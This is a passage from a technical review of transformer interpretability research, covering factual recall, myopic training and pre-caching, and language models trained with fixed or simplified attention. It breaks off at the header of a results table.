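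With three possible answers, some will match by coincidence. A swap after the last layer can't affect the answer, so the match rate there is the baseline. For the full stop in DeepSeek-Coder, the baseline is about 20 per cent, which leaves an effect of about 40 percentage points at the peak. For some questions, the expected answer after a swap is "unknown", so a swap that only erased information could also count as a success.

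The baseline also matters for interpreting the results on rules. When Chauhan and colleagues swapped the last word of a rule such as "All blue things are nice", the match rate never fell below about 40 per cent in any layer of any model. They took this to mean that the models keep returning to the rule. But the rate was still that high after the last layer, where the swap can't have any effect. In DeepSeek-Coder and Gemma, the rate was the same in every layer, as it would be if the swap had no effect.

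Rules with "if" and "then" gave a clearer result. In GPT-2 small, swapping the word after "then" gave a match rate of about 50 per cent in the first layer and about 5 per cent from layer 6 onwards. By the middle of the network, the model no longer relied on information at this word's original position.

### Facts at the last token of a name

At the last token of a name, a language model can store facts that the text doesn't state. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. They used 1,209 prompts that the model completes correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", completed with "Apple". "Beats Music" is the subject, and the other words express the relation. In their account, the model first adds facts about the subject at the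 subject's last token. Information about the relation then reaches the last position of the prompt, and attention heads extract the right fact from the subject.

Researchers examined what the subject's last token holds by converting its hidden state into logits as if it had come from the last layer. They took the 50 highest-ranked tokens and measured what share appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject, leaving out common words. This share rose through the layers to almost 50 per cent, much higher than at the other positions they tested. For "Iron Man", the top tokens at layer 40 included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark".

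Most of this enrichment comes from MLPs. When Geva and colleagues set the MLP outputs at the subject's last token to zero in ten consecutive early layers, the share of related words at layer 40 fell by about 88 per cent. Zeroing the attention outputs in the same way lowered it by less than 30 per cent. The added words therefore come mainly from what the model learned in training, whereas the comma in the party story mostly held information from the text. However, converting a hidden state from the middle of the network into logits shows its content only roughly, and the model may not use the related words that appear.

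They used attention knockout to test what the last position needs from the rest of the prompt, blocking it from attending to chosen positions over a window of nine layers (blocking the relation in only one layer had no significant effect):

| Step | Intervention | Largest effects |
|---|---|---|
| Enriching the subject | Block all but one of the subject's tokens | The answer's probability usually held up if the last token stayed open, and fell by 50 to 100% if only an earlier one did |
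| Passing on the relation | Block the words outside the subject | The answer's probability fell by 35 to 45%, in earlier layers |
| Extracting the answer | Block the subject | The answer's probability fell by up to 60%, in middle to upper layers |

The relation therefore reaches the last position earlier than the subject does. The order was the same in prompts where the relation words came before the subject and so couldn't contain information about it. This matters because words such as "is owned" come after "Beats Music" and may already contain information about it, so blocking them could also remove some of the information about the subject.

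Geva and colleagues also found that blocking the first position hurts predictions whatever token is there. This inflates the results in the table, because the subject often comes first. When they left the first position open, blocking the subject lowered the answer's probability by at most 40 per cent instead of 60, but the two stages were still visible. This is another reason to be cautious about describing attention to the first token as "null". Heads may gain no information from that position, but blocking it forces them to attend elsewhere.

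### How the answer reaches the last position

Geva and colleagues converted the combined output of each layer's attention heads at the last position into logits to find where the answer first appears. If the model's final answer ranked first in at least one layer, they counted the prompt as a case of extraction by attention. They then repeated the test with some connections blocked.

| Where the last position can attend | Prompts with extraction |
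|---|---|
| Everywhere | 68.2% |
| Only the subject's last token and itself | 44.4% |
| Only the subject | 31.5% |
| Everywhere except the subject | 30.2% |
| Only the first token of the prompt | 0% |

Two positions are enough for about two-thirds of the usual extractions. The attention heads also select the answer rather than copying whatever is most prominent in the subject's hidden state. When the attention output ranked the answer first, it ranked only about 1,000th on average in that hidden state. In about 30 per cent of these cases, the weights of a single head linked one of the subject's tokens to the answer, so some facts seem to be stored partly in the attention heads.

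Extraction also depends on the earlier enrichment. When Geva and colleagues gave later attention layers the subject's hidden states from early layers, the extraction rate fell by up to 50 per cent. Doing the same with the relation's hidden states lowered the rate less. This may explain the order of the steps, since information about the relation is ready to be moved after a few layers, while the subject needs more processing.

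MLPs can produce the answer too. An MLP's output at the last position ranked the answer first in 31.3 per cent of prompts by the same test, and in more than half of those, attention hadn't done so in an earlier layer. The three steps therefore describe the most common route in GPT-2 XL, but not the only one.

### Recalling a fact and completing a fixed phrase

The layer at which information reaches the last position also depends on what the model has to predict. Another researcher compared about 40 prompts in GPT-2 XL using causal tracing, a form of patching. This method adds random noise to one input token's vector, which usually spoils the prediction, then restores the original hidden state at one position and layer and measures how much of the prediction returns. Restoring the noisy token's position helps most in early layers, while restoring the last position helps most in later ones.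 The layer where this changes shows roughly when the information moves.

| Type of prompt | Example | Layers where the information moves |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed string | ".co." followed by "uk" | About 7 to 13 |
| Common English phrase | "From Wikipedia, the free" followed by "encyclopedia" | About 15 to 22 |
| Fact | "The capital city of Wales is called" followed by "Cardiff" | About 25 to 35 |

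The late transfer for facts agrees with the results of Geva and colleagues. The model can recall a fact only after the subject's hidden state has developed. To recall a fixed string, it may need little more than the identity of the earlier tokens, which is available from the first layer.

The result of this comparison has other possible explanations. Fixed strings are easier for the model to predict, and the noisy token is usually closer to the end of the prompt. The researcher checked a few examples for an effect of distance and found little or none, but couldn't separate ease of prediction from the type of prompt. The noise was also strong enough to produce inputs unlike any the model saw in training. Stronger and slightly weaker noise gave similar results, but much weaker noise changed the pattern for some prompts.

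### When earlier positions stop mattering

If a model has collected everything it needs from earlier tokens by a certain layer, damaging their hidden states after that layer should do no harm. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, tested this in four models with 6 to 7 billion parameters and 32 layers (Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Llemma). At a chosen layer, they replaced the hidden state at every position before the current one with a random vector of the same length, or shuffled the numbers within it. In a milder version, they froze the earlier positions, so that all later layers read those positions' hidden states from the chosen layer.

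If noise at earlier positions does little harm to the model's predictions, the model no longer needs the content of those positions. If noise does harm but freezing doesn't, the model still uses that content but doesn't need it to be updated further.

| Task | Depth from which freezing does little harm | Depth from which noise does little harm |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a country's capital | About half of the layers | About 70% of the layers |
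| Adding and subtracting single digits (Llemma only) | Layer 16 | About 90% of the layers |
| Answering questions about a passage | Layer 20 in Llama 2, 25 in Yi and 30 in Mistral | Layers 25 to 27 in Llama 2, but no depth in Yi or Mistral |
| Summarising news articles | Layer 20 in Llama 2 and the top layers in Yi, with a small loss in Mistral | The top layers in Yi, but no depth in Llama 2 or Mistral |

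Ben-Artzy and Schwartz conclude that models first gather information from earlier tokens, then process it at the current token. Models fit this description well when they name a capital. When the researchers replaced the hidden state of "Italy" with that of "France", the models answered "Paris" if the swap was made in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers and "Rome" if it was made later.

The other tasks fit less well. Answering a question about a passage or summarising an article requires retrieving many details, and most of the models kept using earlier positions almost to the last layer. In the arithmetic task, Llemma's accuracy fell to chance whenever the researchers skipped attention in the later layers, however late they started. Failures under noise are harder to interpret than successes, because heads that still attend to earlier positions copy noise into the current one, which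 can spoil an answer that was already there. Freezing avoids this problem, but Mistral still needed 30 of its 32 layers to answer questions about a passage as well as usual.

These depths may not apply to models of GPT-2's size. The closest test at that scale is the one in which Chauhan and colleagues kept only the question mark and zeroed every other position. If GPT-2 small produces its answer at the question mark, this removes all the earlier positions, as noise does in the larger models. Accuracy was high when they did this after layer 7, the eighth of 12 layers and about two-thirds of the way through the network. That is close to the depth at which the larger models stopped needing the name of the country. But this result comes from one fine-tuned model on one kind of problem, and the same test gave the puzzling success at layer 4.

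## Are hidden states prepared for later tokens? Training without gradients to the past

The comma after "Jack loves parties" holds information that a later prediction needs, even though the loss at the comma depends only on how well the model predicts the next token. Hidden states can also reveal words several tokens ahead. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested this in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They took the hidden state at one token, inserted it into an unrelated prompt optimised to bring out its contents, and checked which words the model produced. At the best layers, this recovered tokens beyond the next one more than 48 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a baseline that used only which tokens tend to follow which. All the test cases came from places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which probably made the later tokens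 easier to predict too.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, consider two explanations for why earlier hidden states are useful later. Under the *pre-caching* explanation, the model learns to compute things at one position because later positions will need them, even if they don't help predict the next token. Under the *breadcrumbs* explanation, the model computes what helps predict the next token at each position, and this happens to be useful at later positions too. To tell these apart, they trained models in which the loss at one position can't change what earlier positions compute, and measured how much worse these models predicted.

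### The gradient as a sum over pairs of positions

Training repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters to lower the loss, and the gradient shows how the loss responds to each parameter. A transformer uses the same parameters $\theta$ at every position. To see where the gradient comes from, imagine that each position $i$ has its own copy, $\theta_i$. The loss at position $j$, written $\ell_j$, depends only on the copies at positions 1 to $j$, because the causal mask hides everything later. The full gradient is then

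$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=i}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j ,$$

with all the copies set equal to $\theta$ after differentiating.

A text of three tokens gives six terms. The three with $i = j$ improve each position's own prediction. The other three, (1,2), (1,3) and (2,3), change the computation at an earlier position to improve a later prediction, so they reward pre-caching. *Myopic training* leaves them out. A 64-token text has 64 terms with $i = j$ and 2,016 with $i < j$, but these counts don't measure how strong each group is. Wu and colleagues measured both parts of the gradient in Pythia-410M at many points in training, and the part for the position's own prediction was consistently larger.

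An invented example shows the effect of leaving out these terms. Suppose the hidden state at position 1 is a single number $h$, and the loss there is $(h-1)^2$. Position 2 also uses $h$, and its loss is $(h-3)^2$. Ordinary training minimises the sum, so $h$ is 2 and the total loss is 1 + 1 = 2. Myopic training minimises only the loss at position 1, so $h$ is 1 and the total is 0 + 4 = 4. The difference between the totals, 2, is the *myopia gap*. If $h = 1$ were also best for position 2, the gap would be zero and $h$ would be a perfect breadcrumb.

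For a transformer, Wu and colleagues call parameters $\tilde\theta$ myopic if

$$\tilde\theta \in \arg\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(\tilde\theta, \dots, \tilde\theta, \theta).$$

In words, if the model computes all earlier hidden states with $\tilde\theta$, no other parameters at the current position would predict the next token better on average. The myopia gap is the lowest loss a myopic model can reach minus the lowest loss any model with the same architecture can reach. Wu and colleagues prove that myopic training finds myopic parameters under certain conditions, including that the loss has a single minimum. Real transformers don't meet that condition, so the difference in loss between two trained models is only an estimate of the myopia gap.

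When a myopic model runs, its heads attend to earlier positions and copy from them as in an ordinary model. Only the gradient calculation differs, because it treats earlier hidden states as fixed numbers. The model can learn to use whatever those states contain, but the loss on a later token can't train the model to store more useful information in them.

### A task that requires preparation

Wu and colleagues first built a task that a small model can hardly solve without pre-caching. At each position $n$, the model receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. It has to output

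$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\, x_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\, x_n .$$

The model has to output $x_n$ when the switch is off, and the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers when it is on. The correct output at position $n$ never includes $\sin(10x_n)$, which also has almost no correlation with $x_n$, so computing it at that position helps only later positions.

A two-layer transformer can compute $\sin(10x_n)$ at every position in the first layer and use attention in the second to add up the ten values. Without this preparation, the second layer must collect ten raw numbers and work out all ten sines at once, which is much harder with the same number of parameters. Dividing the loss by $p$, the share of positions that require the sum, gives these results:

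| Training | $p$ = 0.01 | $p$ = 0.1 | $p$ = 0.3 | $p$ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.007 |
| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

A model that always outputs zero scores 1.26, so the myopic models learned little or nothing about the sum. In the ordinary models, $\sin(10x_n)$ was easy to read from the hidden state after the first layer. They learned to compute it even when $p$ was 0.01, which leaves only about a 10 per cent chance that a particular sine will be needed at some later position.

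Multiplication gave a less extreme result. Wu and colleagues trained models with GPT-2 small's architecture to multiply numbers of up to eight digits, and the ordinary model was more accurate than the myopic one. They then trained both kinds on numbers of up to five digits, padded with zeros to a length of either five or ten. The extra zeros made the ordinary model more accurate and the myopic model much less accurate. The zeros add no information about the problem, so the ordinary model seems to use their positions for intermediate steps. Myopic training does not reward this, and the longer input may make it harder for the myopic model's heads to attend to the right digits.

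These tasks show that transformers can learn to pre-cache, and that myopic training prevents it. But the sine task separates what is useful at the current position from what is useful at later ones, and the two probably overlap much more in ordinary text.

### The cost on ordinary text

For natural language, Wu and colleagues trained models with GPT-2 small's architecture from scratch on 4.6 million sequences from MS MARCO, a collection of web text and search queries. They cut each sequence to 64 tokens and used it once.

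| Model | Use of earlier positions | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Reads earlier states, and later losses help to shape them | 3.28 |
| Myopic | Reads earlier states, but later losses can't shape them | 3.40 |
| Local myopic | Reads earlier states supplied by the finished ordinary model | 3.26 |
| No context | Earlier keys and values are zero in training and testing | 5.33 |

Access to earlier positions lowers the ordinary model's loss by 5.33 − 3.28 = 2.05 nats. The myopia gap is 0.12 nats, about 6 per cent of that reduction, so the myopic model keeps about 94 per cent of the benefit of context. Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what GPT-2-sized models gain from earlier states.

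The 94 per cent probably overstates the role of breadcrumbs, because some of it doesn't depend on any computation at earlier positions. A hidden state starts as the vector for its token, so even a myopic model can read which words came before. A useful extra baseline would be a model whose heads could read only the original token and position vectors at earlier positions. Its loss would show how much of the 2.05 nats comes from access to the earlier words themselves and how much from reusing what the model has computed about them.

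The local myopic model measures how much worse the ordinary model predicts the current token because it also helps with later ones. Wu and colleagues trained the local myopic model from scratch while the frozen ordinary model supplied all the earlier hidden states, so it didn't have to store anything for later tokens. In the invented example, this corresponds to moving $h$ from 2 to 1, which lowers the loss at position 1 by 1. In the real model, the loss was only 0.02 nats lower. This result matters because the myopia gap could also be small if early positions gained a lot from myopic training and later ones lost slightly more. However, 0.02 nats is a small difference when each model was trained only once, and better training of the local myopic model might have increased it.

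The loss at each position shows a similar trade-off on a small scale. On a 100,000-token sample of old books, the myopic model predicted better than the ordinary one at the start of the 64-token window, then fell behind as the amount of earlier text grew. The average gap was 0.10 nats. Pre-caching would produce this pattern, because early positions have the most later positions to prepare for.

The gap might also be larger on longer texts, since these models never processed more than 64 tokens at a time. But part of the 0.12-nat gap may reflect slower learning, because both models trained for the same number of steps and the myopic one received less training signal from each text. Longer training could reduce that part.

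### Direct, pre-cached and shared signals

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, describe a third way for a hidden state to acquire information that doesn't help its own prediction, which they call *circuit sharing*. Suppose a feature of the text helps predict the next token at position 50 but not at position 5. Training leads the model to compute the feature at position 50. Because the model uses the same weights at every position, it may also compute the feature at position 5, where later positions can read it.

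To separate the three sources, they choose one hidden state, at layer $k$ and position $i$, and compute the gradient twice. The second time, they treat that hidden state as a constant, which removes every path through it. If $L_j$ is the loss at position $j$ and $L_j^{\text{sg}}$ is the same loss with the state held constant, then

$$\nabla L = \underbrace{\nabla L_i - \nabla L_i^{\text{sg}}}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j > i} \left(\nabla L_j - \nabla L_j^{\text{sg}}\right)}_{\text{pre-cached}} + \underbrace{\sum_j \nabla L_j^{\text{sg}}}_{\text{shared}} .$$

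The direct part improves the prediction at position $i$ through the chosen state, and the pre-cached part improves later predictions through that state. The shared part comes from every path that avoids the state, but it still changes the state because those paths use the same weights.

Myopic training removes the pre-cached part and leaves the shared part. A small myopia gap therefore doesn't prove that each state contains only the information needed for its own prediction. Myopic parameters are defined by an average over positions, so a feature that helps at some positions can appear at all of them.

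To stop positions from sharing weights, Rofin and colleagues use one set of weights up to a chosen position and a second set after it. The later model still attends to the earlier model's states. In ordinary training, losses after the split can therefore still improve the earlier model, because their gradients reach it through attention. If training is also myopic, meaning that gradients don't flow back to earlier positions, those losses don't affect the earlier model.

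They tried all four combinations on two toy tasks, using two-layer models and a vocabulary of three tokens. Each text began with ten random tokens. In *Majority*, the rest of the text repeated the most common of these tokens, and in *Conditioned Majority*, it repeated the token that had most often come right after "A". The second task needs a circuit like the one behind induction, in which one layer marks each position that follows an "A" and the next layer attends to the marked positions. These marks don't help the model predict the next token while it is still reading random ones.

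| Training | Accuracy on Majority | Accuracy on Conditioned Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 99% |
| Split weights | 100% | 100% |
| Myopic | 100% | 76% |
| Myopic with split weights | 96% | 76% |

Myopic models couldn't learn the task that depends on the marks, and sharing didn't make up for the missing signal. The models' 76 per cent probably comes from cruder strategies, such as choosing the most common token overall, which will often be right with three tokens.

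Sharing was more important in a model that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers can partly reconstruct the board from such a model's hidden states, including squares that don't affect which moves are legal next. To find out why the model learned to represent these squares, Rofin and colleagues trained a model, found the directions in its hidden states that represent each square, and then repeated the training exactly. At each step of the second run, they calculated how far each part of the gradient moved the hidden state towards its final value along those directions.

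For squares that don't affect the next move, the direct part had no clear effect (95 per cent confidence interval −4.7 to 2.7). The pre-cached part had a small positive effect (0.6 to 3.1), and the shared part had a larger one (2.9 to 9.9). So most of what the model learned about these squares seems to come from positions where the same squares did affect the next move. These results come from one training run and cover only the 16 central squares. A myopic version of the model never reached the same accuracy and represented the board much worse.

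### A much larger gap on children's stories

Rofin and colleagues also trained small language models on 64-token extracts from TinyStories. The loss was 2.53 nats with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. This gap of 0.76 nats is more than six times the one Wu and colleagues found on web text.

A word's part of speech and grammatical role were about as easy to read from the hidden states after myopic training as after ordinary training, and the direct signal contributed most to these features. The one exception among the features tested was how far into the original story an extract came from. For this feature, the pre-cached signal contributed more than the direct signal in the middle layers. This is a plausible use for preparation, but it doesn't seem enough to account for 0.76 nats.

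The two language experiments differ in several ways. The TinyStories model has a third as many layers as GPT-2 small and a hidden state a sixth as wide. It also saw only about a million sequences in training, counting repeats, so slower learning could have hurt the myopic version more. The gap on TinyStories cannot be expressed as a share of the benefit of context, because that experiment has no baseline without context.

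The papers also describe different places to stop the gradient. When a head at position $i$ attends to an earlier position $j$, it adds $\alpha_{ij} W_O W_V x_j$ to the hidden state. Wu and colleagues treat the earlier hidden state $x_j$ as fixed but let the loss at position $i$ train $W_V$ and the key matrix $W_K$, so the head can learn how to read earlier states. Rofin and colleagues write that it is enough to stop the gradient *after* computing the keys and values, which would make all of $W_V x_j$ fixed. Then $W_K$ and $W_V$ could learn only from each position's attention to itself, and heads would have trouble learning what to copy from earlier positions.

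This stricter version limits how well later positions learn to read as well as what earlier positions learn to store. That would increase the loss for a reason unrelated to pre-caching, which could explain part of the larger gap. But Rofin and colleagues present their method as the same one that Wu and colleagues used, so their code may work the same way despite the description. Running both versions on the same data would show how much the difference matters.

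### Can a myopic model learn induction?

A gap of only 0.12 nats on web text may seem surprising if myopic models can't learn an induction-like task. One possible reason for the small gap is that induction depends on information about the preceding token, which doesn't help predict the next token in random sequences but does in ordinary text. After "York", for example, "City" is much more likely if the word before was "New". Myopic training therefore rewards the model for collecting the preceding token, and an induction head in a later layer could then read it as a breadcrumb.

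Evidence that previous-token heads do more than support copying comes from Kim (2026), in *Which State Should Prediction Read?*. One of the models in the study is an ordinary 12-layer transformer with GPT-2 small's width. Removing its three strongest previous-token heads raised the loss by 0.300 nats on tokens that completed a pair first seen more than 64 positions earlier, and by 0.096 nats on all tokens. Such pairs account for 19.3 per cent of tokens, so the loss on the rest must have risen by about

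$$\frac{0.096 - 0.193 \times 0.300}{0.807} \approx 0.05 \text{ nats},$$

which is nearly twice the effect of removing control heads. This is only indirect support, because the remaining tokens include pairs repeated within 64 positions. The ablation also doesn't show whether the heads help at the position where they act or only at later ones.

The gap could also be small even if the myopic model can't do induction at all. In Wang's experiment, removing more than half of GPT-2 small's copying ability raised its loss on ordinary text by only 0.09 nats. Texts of 64 tokens contain less repetition than longer ones, so removing induction should raise the loss even less there. The average loss therefore can't show whether Wu and colleagues' myopic model learned to copy. Giving it a random sequence twice would test this directly, but neither paper reports such a test.

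### Separate states for storage and prediction

If storing information and predicting the next token compete for space in the same hidden state, a model with a separate state for each job should predict better. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey et al., 2026) tested this by adding a blank token after every real one. The model predicts the next real token at the blank token. Positions more than 64 tokens later can read only the real tokens' states, so these states mainly serve as storage.

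With 131 million parameters, this lowered the loss from 2.858 to 2.810 nats. But the blank tokens also give the model more computation. A control model with the same blank tokens, where one state again did both jobs, had a loss of 2.829. Separating the two jobs therefore accounts for about 0.019 nats, close to the 0.02 that Wu and colleagues measured with the local myopic model. The close match may be partly luck, since the experiments differ, but both results suggest that competition between the jobs raises the loss only slightly. Monea and colleagues found about the same effect at every size they tested, with a difference of 0.020 nats at 1.7 billion parameters.

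Kim separated the jobs more completely by using one stack of layers to store information and another, with its own weights, to predict. This gave a loss of 2.838 nats, compared with 2.865 for an ordinary transformer with the same amount of computation and the same number of parameters outside the token vectors. Letting every prediction layer read the final layer of the storage stack lowered the loss to 2.801, but that gain comes from changing which states the model reads.

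The states in the storage stack predicted the next token poorly. A simple probe on the stack's top layer did about as badly as a table of which token tends to follow which. The information useful to later positions therefore differs from the information useful for predicting the next token, at least when a model can separate the two. Ordinary transformers may avoid most of the conflict by using different layers for each purpose. In Kim's 12-layer transformer, the preceding token was easy to read from the hidden state up to layer 10 but much harder to read in the last two layers.

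### Does preparation matter more in larger models?

Wu and colleagues also compared ordinary and myopic training in Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million parameters up, the gap in loss grew with model size, and they conclude that pre-caching is no longer negligible in a model as large as Pythia 2.8B.

This evidence is weaker than the GPT-2 result because Wu and colleagues continued training finished Pythia models, which may already have learned pre-caching. They did so because 10 million sequences were too few to train the larger models from scratch. The measured gap is too small if some pre-caching survived the myopic training, and too large at the larger sizes if the change of training method disrupted those models more. The largest model also trained on batches an eighth the size of the smallest model's, so it received eight times as many updates.

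Another group of researchers informally trained ordinary and myopic versions of all four GPT-2 sizes, tuning the settings separately for each kind. They too found that myopic training reduced performance very little in the smallest model and more in the larger ones. They published no figures and warned against treating the result as strong evidence.

Rhyming poetry offers a different test, because a model that has chosen a rhyme in advance can write the rest of the line to fit it. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar et al. added a vector to the hidden state at the end of one line. In models with 1 billion parameters or more, this affected both the rhyme at the end of the next line and the words leading up to it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui could also read the coming rhyme from hidden states at the line break, more easily in larger models. But when they patched those states in three families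 of models, they found that only Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters relied on them. Adding a vector can change a model's output even if the model doesn't normally use that information, which may explain why Maar et al. found planning in much smaller models.

Being able to read upcoming words from a hidden state doesn't by itself show pre-caching either. Rofin and colleagues examined 14,565 features in Gemma 2, a model with about 2 billion parameters. They deleted each feature at one token and compared the effect on the next prediction with the effect on later ones. The features that mainly affected later predictions, many of which related to computer code, contributed less than others to reading tokens up to five places ahead. Pal and colleagues' success in reading later tokens from GPT-J's hidden states may therefore depend mostly on features that also help with the next token, as the breadcrumbs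 explanation predicts. However, the test measures what features do in a finished model, and a feature that affects later tokens could have developed because it once helped with the next one.

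## Models trained with fixed or simplified attention

Myopic training restricts the gradients, but the heads still compute attention in the usual way. Other researchers have trained models in which part of the attention mechanism is missing or fixed. As in O'Connor and Andreas's retraining experiments, the rest of the model can adapt, so a small rise in loss shows only that a model *can* predict well without that part.

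| What the restriction removes | How | What the heads can still do |
|---|---|---|
| All mixing between positions | An MLP replaces attention | Nothing that involves earlier tokens |
| Dependence of the attention pattern on the text | The weights are the same for every text | Copy from set places or distances |
| Learned query and key weights | $W_Q$ and $W_K$ keep their random starting values | Attend according to the hidden states, which training still shapes |
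| Context in the queries and keys | Queries and keys come from token vectors | Look for particular tokens and copy the hidden states found there |

### Six replacements for attention

Xue, Moosavi and Aletras (2025), in *Deconstructing Attention*, tested six replacements for standard attention in models based on Qwen2.5, an open model family from Alibaba. They trained models with 70, 160 and 500 million parameters on up to 15 billion tokens, with a context of 2,048 tokens. The 160-million-parameter models have the same dimensions as GPT-2 small, with 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and a hidden state of 768 numbers. All versions of a given size have the same number of parameters.

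The MLP variant processes each position separately. Its output is $W_D\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_G x_i) \odot W_U x_i\big)$, where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors element by element and SiLU is a smooth function that pushes negative numbers towards zero. The other five variants keep the usual weighted sum, $W_O \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} W_V x_j$, and change how the model computes the weights. With $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, they are:

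| Variant | Query and key at position $i$ | Weight on position $j$, before rescaling to sum to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $W_Q x_i$ and $W_K x_i$ | $\exp(s_{ij})$ |
| Approximate | $W_Q x_i$ and $W_K x_i$ | $1 + s_{ij} + s_{ij}^2/2$ |
| Non-approximate | $\mathrm{SiLU}(W_Q x_i)$ and $W_K x_i$ | $\exp(s_{jj})$ |
| RndEmbQK | $W_Q r_i$ and $W_K r_i$ | $\exp(s_{ij})$ |
| FixedSeqQK | $W_Q f_i$ and $W_K f_i$ | $\exp(s_{ij})$ |
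| StaticEmbQK | $W_Q e_i$ and $W_K e_i$ | $\exp(s_{ij})$ |

Here $e_i$ is the vector of the token at position $i$. The vector $r_i$ is the model's hidden state at position $i$ when its input is a fixed sequence of random vectors, and $f_i$ is the hidden state there when the input is one fixed piece of web text. RndEmbQK and FixedSeqQK therefore use the same attention pattern for every input text, although that pattern can be learned in training. In the Non-approximate variant, the score depends only on the position being attended to, so the earlier positions are ranked in the same order at every later position.

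Xue and colleagues used each variant either in every layer or in alternate layers, with ordinary attention in the rest. The table shows results for models with 500 million parameters. LAMBADA tests how well a model predicts the last word of a passage, using words that people can guess only if they see the whole passage.

| Variant | WikiText perplexity, all layers | WikiText perplexity, alternate layers | LAMBADA accuracy, all layers |
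|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38.1 | – | 22.9% |
| Approximate | 47.9 | 39.4 | 18.5% |
| FixedSeqQK | 79.1 | 38.5 | 1.4% |
| StaticEmbQK | 79.9 | 38.7 | 3.3% |
| RndEmbQK | 84.8 | 39.3 | 1.3% |
| MLP | 993.5 | 45.8 | 0% |
| Non-approximate | About 9,000 | 39.4 | 0% |

Converted from perplexity to loss, the results are 6.90 nats with no mixing and 3.64 with ordinary attention, so attention lowers the loss by 3.26 nats. FixedSeqQK, whose heads attend to the same positions in every text, has a loss of 4.37, so it achieves about 78 per cent of that reduction. This is plausible because much of the benefit of context comes from the last few tokens, which a fixed pattern can always include.

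The remaining 22 per cent is still a large loss, and it grows with context length. FixedSeqQK is 0.36 nats worse than ordinary attention with 128 tokens of context and 0.73 nats worse with 2,048, so choosing where to attend matters more when there are more tokens to choose from.

The Non-approximate model failed to train, so its result gives little evidence about which features of attention are necessary. Its attention scores exceeded 1,000 in the last layers, where the softmax gives nearly all the weight to one position. A version with 1.7 billion parameters, based on a newer design that normalises queries and keys, reached a perplexity of 67.3, compared with 27.6 for ordinary attention.

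### Queries and keys that contain no context

In StaticEmbQK, heads still copy values computed from earlier hidden states, but the keys that help determine where they attend don't come from those states. A head can select the word "Paris", for example, and copy what the model has computed at that position, but it can't select a word by criteria such as "comes after Paris" or "is the subject of the sentence".

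The usual form of induction is impossible here because an induction head needs a key that records the preceding token, and a StaticEmbQK key records only the token itself. (The smeared keys of Olsson and colleagues, by contrast, mix in the preceding token's key.) Heads in every layer are therefore like those in an ordinary model's first layer, which can't complete a repeated pattern. The model might still copy less directly. A head could average the hidden states of many positions, each recording a pair such as "A then B", and an MLP could pick out the pair that starts with the current token. In a long text, the average would mix so many pairs that the right one would be harder to pick out.

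StaticEmbQK also removes context from the queries. In GPT-2 small, the S-inhibition heads redirect the name movers' attention by changing their queries, and L10H7 uses a query containing the model's current prediction to find the word it suppresses. Neither mechanism is possible in StaticEmbQK. The 0.74-nat gap between this model and the ordinary one therefore reflects the loss of context from both queries and keys, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

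The gap also doesn't measure how much useful content earlier hidden states hold, because the values still come from those states. Measuring that would require the reverse design, with ordinary queries and keys but values computed from token vectors. Such a model could use context to choose where to attend, but could copy only the identity of the tokens it attended to. It would be close to the baseline that Wu and colleagues' study of myopic training lacks.

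StaticEmbQK outperforms both variants with fixed patterns on LAMBADA, but one of them, FixedSeqQK, has a slightly lower perplexity on WikiText and a slightly higher average score on seven other language tests. These results don't fully support Xue and colleagues' statement that StaticEmbQK consistently outperforms both. Matching tokens by identity seems to add little to a good fixed pattern when the keys can't include context.

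### Ordinary attention in some of the layers

The differences almost disappear when every other layer has ordinary attention. StaticEmbQK's perplexity is 38.7, only 0.016 nats worse than the ordinary model, and the other variants that mix positions are within 0.034 nats of it. Even the MLP variant, which doesn't mix positions in half its layers, is 0.18 nats worse.

In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, RndEmbQK raised perplexity from 27.6 to 54.9 when it was in every layer, but only to 28.0 when it was in every other layer. The smaller models gave similar results. With RndEmbQK in every other layer, perplexity was within 1.2 of the ordinary model's at 70, 160 and 500 million parameters.

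Xue and colleagues also varied which layers kept ordinary attention in the 500-million-parameter model. Perplexity stayed around 40 even when only six of the 24 layers kept it. With RndEmbQK in every layer except the last, perplexity was comparable to the ordinary model's, but LAMBADA accuracy fell to zero. Average perplexity can therefore stay similar even when a model loses an ability that few tokens require.

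Deleting the simplified layers from the trained models, to check that they contribute something, raised perplexity to at least 20,000. This is weak evidence about attention, because the deletion also removed the layers' MLPs, and a model that loses half its layers without retraining would probably fail anyway. The MLP variant, which has no mixing between tokens in alternate layers, is a better control. Its perplexity is 45.8, compared with 39.3 when those layers use RndEmbQK's fixed patterns, so the fixed patterns lower the loss by about 0.15 nats.

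### Random query and key weights

Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) removed less of the attention mechanism in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*. In their Frozen-QK model, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ keep their random starting values while everything else trains. They compared it with an ordinary transformer and with MixiT, a model that mixes positions using fixed random matrices. The language models had 8 or 12 layers and a context of 256 tokens.

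| Measure | Ordinary | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
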